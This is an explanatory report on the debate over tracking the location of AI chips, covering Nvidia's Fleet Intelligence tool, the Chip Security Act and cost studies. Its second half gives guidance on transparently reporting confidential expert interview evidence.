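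China also put pressure on Nvidia. In late July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American plans for location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia responded publicly that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches (features for disabling a chip remotely), and argued that both were a bad idea.

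The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, answers Nvidia in *The Chip Security Act*. It quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia had therefore rejected something the bill did not require, and in its statement it did not say whether a chip could report its location.

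However, Nvidia had some reason to fear that Congress would ask for location reports first and remote control later. Foster had told Reuters in May that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, which is hard to distinguish from a kill switch. IAPS had written in 2024 that regulators might one day use location information to lock chips down remotely or throttle them. This fear is a forecast about politics, so neither the text of the current bill nor an engineer's opinion can refute it.

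### Nvidia confirms that it has a tool

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and had demonstrated it privately in recent months. An early version of the story, reprinted in The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, attributed this to unnamed sources. A later version, published in Deccan Chronicle under the same title, said Nvidia had confirmed it. A Tom's Hardware article based on the same reporting said Nvidia had not formally confirmed that the software could determine a chip's physical location.

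The three articles contain one news agency's reporting at different stages, plus Nvidia's confirmation, which is the only part that matters much. A researcher who collected all three might mistake them for several sources that partly disagreed.

Customers could choose whether to install the software, later named Fleet Intelligence. It used the chips' confidential-computing features and, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, estimated a rough location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. CNAS and IAPS had proposed this timing method.

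The confirmation settled part of the dispute, because it showed that Nvidia had used software to get a rough location from chips already on the market. "Cannot track" was therefore wrong if it meant that this was impossible, but it could still be right if it meant that Nvidia could not locate a chip whose owner refused to install the software.

Nvidia presented the tool as a way for data-centre operators to oversee their GPUs and monitor their condition. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A plausible commercial reason is that buyers who are happy to track their own chips may object to the American government receiving the same location data.

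### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

Three months later, the SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

A mandate would have been new. "Untested" was fair if it meant untested on a national scale or against owners who cheat, but too strong if it meant the basic technique, which one of the SIA's own members had been demonstrating to customers or officials. "Potentially infeasible" is so weak a claim that no prototype or later engineering discovery could refute it.

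The SIA also speaks for many companies. A member whose chips lack a built-in key and the ability to prove their identity might find a mandate much harder to meet than Nvidia would. The phrase could therefore be accurate for some members but misleading about Nvidia, whose chips dominate the market. An interviewer could have asked the SIA which members it had consulted and whether any of them had tried to build the feature.

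The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that month also makes "infeasible" harder to interpret. As Rehman points out, its definition of a chip security mechanism includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as well as software, firmware and hardware. Companies can arrange audits, so at least one way of complying was feasible, though perhaps expensive. But the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and the SIA could reasonably worry that it would choose a harder one.

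Rehman also notes that the March text allowed much more time than the original bill, and assumes that pressure from the SIA was the main reason. She says she has no legal training, and she offers no evidence about the negotiations. If she is right, the industry needed only to express a loosely worded doubt to get a longer deadline.

### An admission that nobody wrote down

In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether its Fleet Intelligence software could help prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), the company declined to answer directly. It replied that governments and media had found "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. This was a change from Nvidia's earlier position that there was no evidence of smuggling.

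On 12 November, the magazine published an interview with Foster. He said that when technical safeguards came up in his discussions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked whether his account was accurate.

The word "this" in the quotation is ambiguous. The magazine took it to mean the requirements of the Chip Security Act, which companies could meet through inspections, company attestations or timing signals. The Nvidia representative may have meant only that the company can report where cooperative customers' chips are, which it had confirmed eleven months earlier, or may have been making the much bigger claim that it can catch smugglers. Foster could probably have found out which by asking for an example, or for the failure rate the company expected.

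He also told the magazine that he had not asked why Nvidia, if it was able to adopt tracking tools, wasn't doing so voluntarily. The answer might have shown whether the remaining obstacle was technical or commercial.

Foster's account deserves some weight, because Nvidia did not obviously benefit from admitting that it could meet requirements its trade body was calling potentially infeasible. But Foster was a cosponsor who planned to introduce a stricter bill, so he had an interest in remembering a clear yes, and the representatives had an interest in sounding helpful to a lawmaker. Nvidia's silence is weak evidence, because the company had other things to deal with: Huang resigned as chief executive on the day the article appeared, and the board did not reinstate him until 11 days later.

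The Center for AI Safety also writes that Nvidia "agrees it can implement software-based location verification". This would support Foster only if the Center heard it from Nvidia separately, rather than relying on Foster or on the December confirmation. It is also a campaigner's paraphrase, and it is about whether Nvidia can build the software, not how well the software would resist a smuggler.

### From an option to a requirement

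*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, published by Tom's Hardware, describes a report that by early November cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to have official partner status. On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at all "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

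Nvidia described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products" for BIS audits, and said it already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company put the announcement under a heading about technology to combat "Smuggling and Diversion", although eleven months earlier it had been reluctant to discuss smuggling in connection with the tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the whole package was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

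The requirement is better evidence than any of Nvidia's earlier statements because the company has something to lose by imposing it. Some customers will dislike it, and a conspicuous failure would embarrass Nvidia in front of Congress. Nvidia evidently believes the tool works well enough on ordinary customers' machines to require it. The requirement doesn't show that Nvidia thinks the tool can defeat smugglers, and the company says it will continue checking customers' sites after shipment.

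A smuggler like the Malaysian shell company in the CNAS paper could avoid the announced requirement by posing as an ordinary business buying chips for its own use. If it posed as a cloud provider, it would now have to use the tool, and somebody might notice when its chips stopped reporting. The 100,000 GPUs covered so far are fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years.

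Three days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written statement, Huang said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". His admission that smuggling happens is highly credible because it harmed Nvidia's earlier case. His claim that no company can stop it alone is harder to judge, because it is probably true but also spreads the responsibility.

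The table shows whom each speaker was addressing, what they stood to gain, and how later evidence affected the claim.

| Statement | Main audience | Speaker's interest | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, by May 2025: cannot track chips after sale | Regulators and customers | Avoiding a new duty; protecting sales in China, worth $17 billion in its latest fiscal year | Wrong for customers who install its tool; unresolved for others |
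| Foster, May 2025: the technology is readily available | Congress and the press | Support for his bill | Correct for approximate location with the owner's help |
| Trade associations, July 2025: review feasibility first | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Members would pay for compliance | The June 2026 bill would require a study before rules |
| Nvidia, summer 2025: no kill switches | Beijing, foreign buyers, Washington | Foreign customers' trust | The bill excludes kill switches, but Foster plans a bill on operating licences |
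| Nvidia, December 2025: the tool can indicate a country | Customers and the press | Showing willingness without accepting a mandate | Now in use on more than 100,000 GPUs, by Nvidia's count |
| SIA, March 2026: "potentially infeasible" | Congress | Weaker or later requirements | Too vague to refute |
| Nvidia staff, as Foster recalls: "of course we can do this" | One lawmaker, in private | Good relations with a sponsor of the bill | Fits the November requirement; Nvidia has not commented |
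| Nvidia, 30 November 2026: tool mandatory for foreign neoclouds | Congress, officials, cloud companies | Credibility before the hearings | Too recent to judge |

### What the studies add

While companies and politicians argued, researchers were studying the method. IAPS's 2024 paper, which it called an initial introduction, compared ways of locating chips and discussed what a secure version would need, including protection against owners with strong reasons to give false information. The later brief informed by seven professors added advice on timing signals across a network.

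A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips added evidence from real hardware. According to Transformer, the demonstration used reference servers on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. This suggested that operators of a location check might not need to buy the 100 to 500 servers that IAPS had allowed for, at about $25,000 each per year. The demonstration supports Foster's claim that the chips already contain what a basic check needs. It can't show how the check would perform against an owner trying to defeat it, because the people who stage a demonstration want it to succeed.

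The most thorough of these studies is *Tracking AI Chips* by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published in September 2026. It reviewed physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation through satellites, network connections or timed signals. It judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also weak on verifiability or accuracy.

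Nvidia markets Fleet Intelligence largely as software for managing a fleet of GPUs, and CSET rejected inventory tools as insecure. If the tool's location estimate comes from timed signals, as Reuters' sources said, it is closer to a method that CSET approved. But CSET wants a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. In the system that Reuters described, Nvidia owned the servers, and it would lose sales if the tool exposed a large customer.

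CSET estimated what the two remaining methods, timed signals and physical inspections, would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never detected more chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET recommends timed signals for routine checks and a small number of physical inspections to follow up leads.

Each of the ten million scenarios combines assumed rather than observed values for quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the number of smuggled chips. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg and says it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 if half were hidden and a million if 90% were.

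That fivefold difference would affect both methods similarly, because at the higher figure each would find roughly five times as many chips for the same money. The ranking can therefore be reliable even though the estimate of smuggled chips is not. But whether either method is worth its cost could depend entirely on whether the number is 200,000 or a million.

Some inputs for such a model are public or easy to measure, such as the price of renting a server. Companies hold other inputs privately, such as the cost of maintaining the firmware and the share of honest owners' chips that would fail a check in a normal month. Anyone who uses the result in a policy debate should find out who supplied the private figures and whether the ranking would change if those figures were wrong in the supplier's favour.

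CSET expects location verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Marketplace in August 2025 that location trackers could be an effective deterrent. A year later, he told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much was "unknowable". His greater caution after studying the proposal closely makes the findings easier to trust.

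### Owners who cooperate and owners who do not

Engineers can now establish the approximate location of a working AI chip if its owner cooperates. Nvidia's confirmation, the H100 demonstration and outsiders' timing tests on rented GPUs all support this. The location may be no more precise than the country, and Nvidia's November announcement gives no figure for how often the tool identifies the correct one.

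Avellar and Grunewald note that timing checks also offer limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before anyone has installed the chips. Investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit, Transformer reports, so a stolen shipment might never appear in the system.

Supporters reply that a check can help even if it never locates a smuggled chip. Fist argued in 2025 that officials could use it to identify the chips they need not worry about. In a hypothetical case, companies have exported a million chips and smugglers have taken 50,000 of them. None of the smuggled chips pass the check, and 2% of the other 950,000 also fail because of ordinary faults. Officials then have a list of 69,000 chips, of which 50,000, or 72%, were smuggled. Without the check, if they chose chips to investigate at random, only about 5% would be smuggled.

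The result depends heavily on the two assumptions.

| Honest chips that fail | Smuggled chips that pass | Chips on the list | Share of the list that is smuggled | Smuggled chips wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 69,000 | 72% | 0 |
| 20% | None | 240,000 | 21% | 0 |
| 2% | Half | 44,000 | 57% | 25,000 |
| 20% | Half | 215,000 | 12% | 25,000 |

Even in the worst row, a chip on the list is more than twice as likely to be smuggled as one chosen at random. But the system would also clear 25,000 smuggled chips, and officials might stop looking for them. Critics who stress deception worry about this false reassurance, while supporters such as AI Frontiers stress that an imperfect check would still give early warning, and both can be right. Cloud operators know most about how often chips that haven't been smuggled would fail the check, but nobody can measure in advance how often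 future smugglers would get past it.

The answer also depends on how much effort the deception takes. IAPS doubted that such a check could reliably stop a determined adversary. CSET found timed signals secure enough to recommend, but someone might still be able to defeat them. A trader who smuggles a few dozen chips has less money and skill for evasion than a state-backed organisation.

### Cost at scale

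IAPS's estimate of under $1 million for a software-only scheme and CSET's description of the cost as "non-trivial" contradict each other less than they seem to. Even Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers, spread over a million chips, would be only $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year, which is trivial compared with a chip's price of tens of thousands of dollars.

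Staff would probably cost more than servers. In the first row of the example, 19,000 honest chips fail the check. If they sit in groups of 100, somebody has to find out what went wrong at 190 sites. At a 20% failure rate, the number rises to 1,900. If each case cost $5,000 to resolve, following up every failure would cost about $1 million at the lower rate and $9.5 million at the higher one, each time officials ran the check. BIS has few staff for such work. A study that counts only software and servers can therefore mislead the people who have to pay for the system, even if its figures are accurate.

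Tighter controls may burden customers too. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, said that honest customers in Malaysia now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He meant the Commerce Department's new rules, not Nvidia's tool, and did not yet know whether the rules would slow his business.

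### Security risk and customers' trust

Any software that reports on a chip could contain flaws, and a central list of the locations of the world's AI chips would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. CSET wants a single body to know each chip's intended location, because smugglers could otherwise exploit every change of ownership, but keeping that information in one place would concentrate the risk.

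The risk depends on the design. Timing can show that a chip is within a certain distance without revealing its exact address or the data it is processing. A system that only reads information is less dangerous than one that can switch chips off. Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence is open source, so outsiders can examine part of the design, but they can't read the chip's firmware.

The commercial objection is that foreign buyers may not care about these distinctions. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim was to preserve America's lead in AI. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that buyers may turn to suppliers whose products have no American oversight features. If enough of them did, the United States would lose the sales and the ability to see where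 the chips were. Huawei is the most obvious alternative, although its chips were still far behind American ones in quality and scale in 2025, according to Transformer.

CNAS (2025) proposed a milder version that might reduce distrust. A chip's owner would use the software to prove that the chip was not in China, without revealing where it was. This would suit a buyer in Dubai who wants to keep a data centre's location private, but not a Chinese buyer who may lawfully own the chip.

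There is little evidence yet on how buyers will react. Rudometkin said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped his customers get approval for GPUs, which suggests some buyers will accept monitoring in exchange for access. Nvidia's requirement should produce better evidence, since researchers can watch whether foreign cloud companies switch suppliers during 2027. They will have to allow for the licensing rules, which the government introduced in the same month for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A Malaysian company that stops buying from Nvidia may object to the tool or may have failed to get a licence, so it would help to interview buyers as well as count their orders.

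## Reporting expert evidence so that readers can judge it

When Reuters reported in May 2025 that independent technical experts thought chip tracking was possible, readers could not tell how many experts it had asked. A feasibility study has much more room for such details than a news story, but researchers often leave them out. Tuncel's *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* examined 145 articles, published in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2023, that used interviews with politicians, officials and other influential people. About 26% did not give the number of interviews, 71% did not discuss recruitment, and 88% did not explain why they had named the interviewees or kept them anonymous.

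### What readers need to know

Readers first need to know who could have answered but didn't. Bleich and Pekkanen (2015), two political scientists, propose that researchers publish a table of everyone they approached. The table would record whether each person agreed, declined or never replied, who recommended them, and how long the interview lasted. Much of this is safe to publish even if every interview was confidential. A study of chips could report how many people in each group agreed, declined or never replied.

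| Group | Approached | Interviewed | Declined | No reply | Did the last interview add anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer's current staff | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 | No interviews |
| Chip designer's former staff | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Rival designers' engineers | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Cloud operators' firmware managers | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The first row matters most because it shows that none of the designer's current staff took part. Researchers seldom report who did not take part. Of the 56 health studies reviewed in *Critical Appraisal of Qualitative Studies of Muslim Females' Perceptions of Physical Activity*, only 15% reported how many people refused or dropped out, and why.

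The report should also give the dates of the interviews, the exact questions, the terms of attribution and the study's funders. If a company read a draft, readers need to know what changed. "The designer corrected two facts and asked us to cut a paragraph, which we kept" is much more informative than "reviewed for accuracy". An interviewee who rejects a finding should be able to explain why in a sentence or two of her own.

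Finally, the report should mark every conclusion that depends on private testimony alone, because readers have to take it on trust. They can't check a claim about unpublished firmware the way they can check one about network delay, by renting a server.

### What existing standards ask for

COREQ is a checklist from health research for reporting interviews and focus groups. Its 32 items cover the research team, the study design, and the analysis and findings, according to *Analyzing non-technical skills in the sharp end of facilities/utilities operations*, which used the checklist in a study of oil and gas plants. *Patients' experiences across the trajectory of atrial fibrillation* reprints the wording of many items. Several suit a study of chips well. One covers whether the interviewer already knew the participants, which is likely in a small field. Another covers whether anyone else was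 present, which matters because an engineer may well answer differently with her employer's lawyer on the call.

Other COREQ items matter less here, such as the interviewer's gender and the study's methodological tradition. The list also has no item on whether an interviewee's employer would gain from a particular answer. Adapting it is reasonable and has a precedent. *Identifying and understanding the health-related quality of life outcomes*, a review of research on transplant patients, removed 19 items and added four.

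EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) calls for three documents. A short public report gives the result, the final wording of the questions, the criteria for choosing experts, the timeline, any limits on using the result, and any complaints from participants. A technical document describes the procedure in enough detail for someone else to repeat it with new experts. A confidential document shows an expert, on request, what she contributed and how the team used it. This third document would be especially useful in a study of chips, because the expert may be the only person outside the team who can notice that the team misunderstood her.

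EFSA publishes the experts' names but does not link them to their answers. It wants experts to speak freely, but recognises that people may take less care if nobody can hold them to their answers. Asking experts for written reasons, and publishing those reasons without names, partly solves this problem.

Under *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, US intelligence analysts should cite the most original source they can and describe what affects its quality, such as its access to the facts, its possible bias and the age of its information. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together. In the invented study, this summary might say that the findings on network delay come from repeatable measurements, while the findings on firmware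 come from private estimates, none of them by the designer's current staff.

The other directive, ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), requires analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and the directive gives each likelihood term a range, so "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence refers to the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. A team might think it very likely that a chip can sign a message quickly but have low confidence because the judgement depends on one engineer's memory. ODNI does not let analysts put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Research at the National Intelligence University found that sentences combining the two had confused senior officials.

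A think tank can't learn from these directives how to describe confidential sources in public, because agencies remove sourcing information before they release a report. Only readers with clearance see the details, so everyone else has to trust the agency.

### Describing a source without exposing her

A useful description of an expert source tells readers how she knows what she reports, how old her knowledge is and what she stands to gain. It doesn't need to include her biography. All the people in these examples are invented.

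| Description | Problem |
|---|---|
| "An industry expert" | Readers can't tell whether she writes firmware or sells servers |
| "An engineer who wrote attestation code for the H100 and left for a university in 2024" | Her former employer could probably name her |
| "A former firmware engineer at the chip's designer, who left within the past five years and has no financial interest in the proposal" | Readers don't learn which part of the firmware she knows |

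The third version is usually the best compromise. Each added detail reduces the number of people who fit the description, often faster than the researchers expect. Suppose a designer has 500 former firmware engineers, 40 of whom worked on security. If six of those 40 left in 2024 and only one of them joined a university, these four harmless-looking details identify one person.

How well a description protects a source's anonymity depends on how many people the employer could match to it, since the employer has personnel records and may know who asked for permission to give an interview. The source can usually estimate this number better than the team can, so the team should show her the exact description before publication.

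Publishing a list of participants makes it harder to keep quotations anonymous. If the list includes only one former firmware engineer from the designer, readers can tell who gave a quotation attributed to "a former firmware engineer", even if hundreds of people have held that job. EFSA therefore advises against giving experts' origins when only one or a few of them share an origin.

Labels such as "Engineer 4" help readers see whether one person supplied several findings, but they also let readers combine clues from different chapters that might identify that person. A report can reduce this risk by using labels only in the table of numerical answers, leaving them off quotations, and stating separately which conclusions depend on a single person.

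Removing names from a transcript offers much less protection than it used to. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI models with web search to link 6 of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific published works. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports identifying 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built synthetic interviews based on real people. They masked names and similar details in a sample of transcripts that AI agents could already identify, and at least one agent could still identify 85.3% of the transcripts.

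The risk is lower for many other people. Wen and Li searched the whole collection of 1,250 real interviews, which covers many occupations, and found 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. But a firmware engineer with patents and conference talks has a public record much like a scientist's. Bleich and Pekkanen thought that publishing full transcripts was ideal where ethics allowed it. For confidential interviews about chips, publishing the questions and a paraphrase of the answers is now safer.

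If a detail could identify a source, it is better to leave it out than to change it. Describing a chip engineer as a server engineer, for example, misleads readers about what she could have known. If no description is both safe and useful, the team can treat her remark as a lead and look for a manual or a test that supports it.

### "Experts say the firmware change is easy"

This sentence leaves out how many experts there were, how they knew, whether anyone disagreed and what "easy" means. The version below uses the invented study from the first table, and all its details are invented too.

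> Between March and May 2026, the team approached 26 people and interviewed nine. It asked how long five engineers would need to write and test an update that lets an H100 sign a number sent by a server. Two former employees of the chip's designer and three engineers at rival firms answered three to six months, based on similar updates they had worked on. Two firmware managers at cloud operators answered at least 12 months, because they would want tests on every type of server they run. The other two interviewees said they did not know. The shorter estimates depend on the chip's existing attestation code being able to sign such a number. Nobody confirmed that it can, and the team found no public document that settles the question. The designer could refute these estimates by showing that the code can sign only full attestation reports. If the code can sign such a number, the update is likely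 (55–80%) to take less than a year. The team has low confidence in this judgement because none of the designer's current staff took part.

The new version is much longer, but it helps the team decide what to do next. The two groups seem to disagree about what counts as testing, so the team can define the term and ask again. The description of the former employees is unlikely to identify them, because a large designer has many. If the text added that both had written the attestation code, their old employer might recognise them.

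Most readers will see only the summary, so it needs a shorter version: "Five of seven people who gave an estimate expected an H100 update to take three to six months, if its existing code can sign a server's number, which nobody has confirmed." The condition belongs in the same sentence as the figure because other writers will copy one sentence without the next. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends stating what an elicitation is for, so that nobody uses its estimates for another purpose. For example, an estimate for the H100 should not be applied to every AI chip.

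### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer who has never seen the interview notes can still find many faults by comparing the report's conclusions with its methods section and its sources.

| What to check | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Who first made each important estimate? | Several papers cite each other, and the report counts one source several times |
| What did the named advisers agree to? | Readers take people who commented on a draft for people who endorse it |
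| Does each estimate keep its conditions in the summary? | A figure for one chip or one attacker becomes a general figure |
| Does the wording of a private claim get stronger between the interview and the conclusion? | "She thought it could" becomes "it can" |
| Which groups refused or never replied? | A large total hides the absence of the people who know |
| Which conclusions would change without one interviewee? | A finding that looks widely supported depends on one person |
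| When did each expert last have direct knowledge? | Old testimony appears as a description of current chips |

Readers may have to trace an estimate through several papers to find its source. If three later papers cited Petrie and Aarne's three-year figure for designing a chip, the evidence would still be what Petrie and Aarne's unnamed sources told them, and the later papers might have omitted a caveat like Ansari's.

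When a report names its advisers, a one-sentence disclaimer is enough, such as RAND's warning that not every expert supports every conclusion. The disclaimer should appear next to the names, because readers who see a former senior official in the acknowledgments may not look for it elsewhere.

Coverage of Representative Foster's November 2026 interview shows how easily a private claim can be reported as fact. Bot Mutiny's headline began "Rep. Foster Says", which attributed the account to him. Newsroom America's began "Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker", which presented his recollection as an established event. A report that cited only the second headline would omit the most important fact about the evidence, that it came from one participant's memory.

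### When chips and firmware change

For testimony about hardware, the report should give the date of the interview, the date of the expert's last direct knowledge, and the chip and firmware version the expert had in mind. An engineer who left a chip design company in 2023 may give an interview in 2026 that somebody cites in 2028. If the report gives only the year of publication, her knowledge will seem much more recent than it is.

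Firmware is harder to track than hardware because an update can change how a chip already in use works, so even a designer's own statements may become outdated. Gu and colleagues suspected that this was why Nvidia named different control processors for the same job in its 2023 talk and in its patents.

The report should therefore list the events that would be reason to reopen each finding. For the H100 update, these might be a firmware release that changes attestation, a published attack on the chip's keys, or a statement from Nvidia about what the existing code can sign. ODNI similarly asks analysts to identify developments that would change their judgements.

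When one of these events occurs, the team should review each finding separately. A new chip does not alter the speed of light in fibre, so the formula for the distance limit stays the same. But the chip's fastest reply time may change, and an estimate of the cost of extracting a key from the old chip may be of little use for the new one. Nvidia's confirmation of its location tool in December 2025 likewise settled the question only for owners who cooperate.

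If a finding may have changed, the team can ask the same experts the one relevant question again and keep both answers with their dates. It should not average them, because the estimates are for different firmware versions. If an expert no longer has access or can't be reached, her earlier answer can stay in the report as evidence about the older version.

A revised report should also explain why a judgement changed. ODNI asks analysts to say whether the change came from new information or different reasoning. If the estimate for a firmware update rises from six months to a year, readers will want to know whether the chip changed, the team interviewed different people, or someone found a mistake. The old version should stay online with a notice at the top, so that people who cited it can see what changed.

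Reporting expert evidence this way depends on keeping records. For a source such as a telephone conversation, ODNI requires agencies to keep a record for at least a year. If a report's judgements apply to a stated period, agencies must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. A research team that has promised to delete its recordings can keep the notes the expert approved and store her name separately, so that someone can later ask her whether her answer also applies to the next chip.
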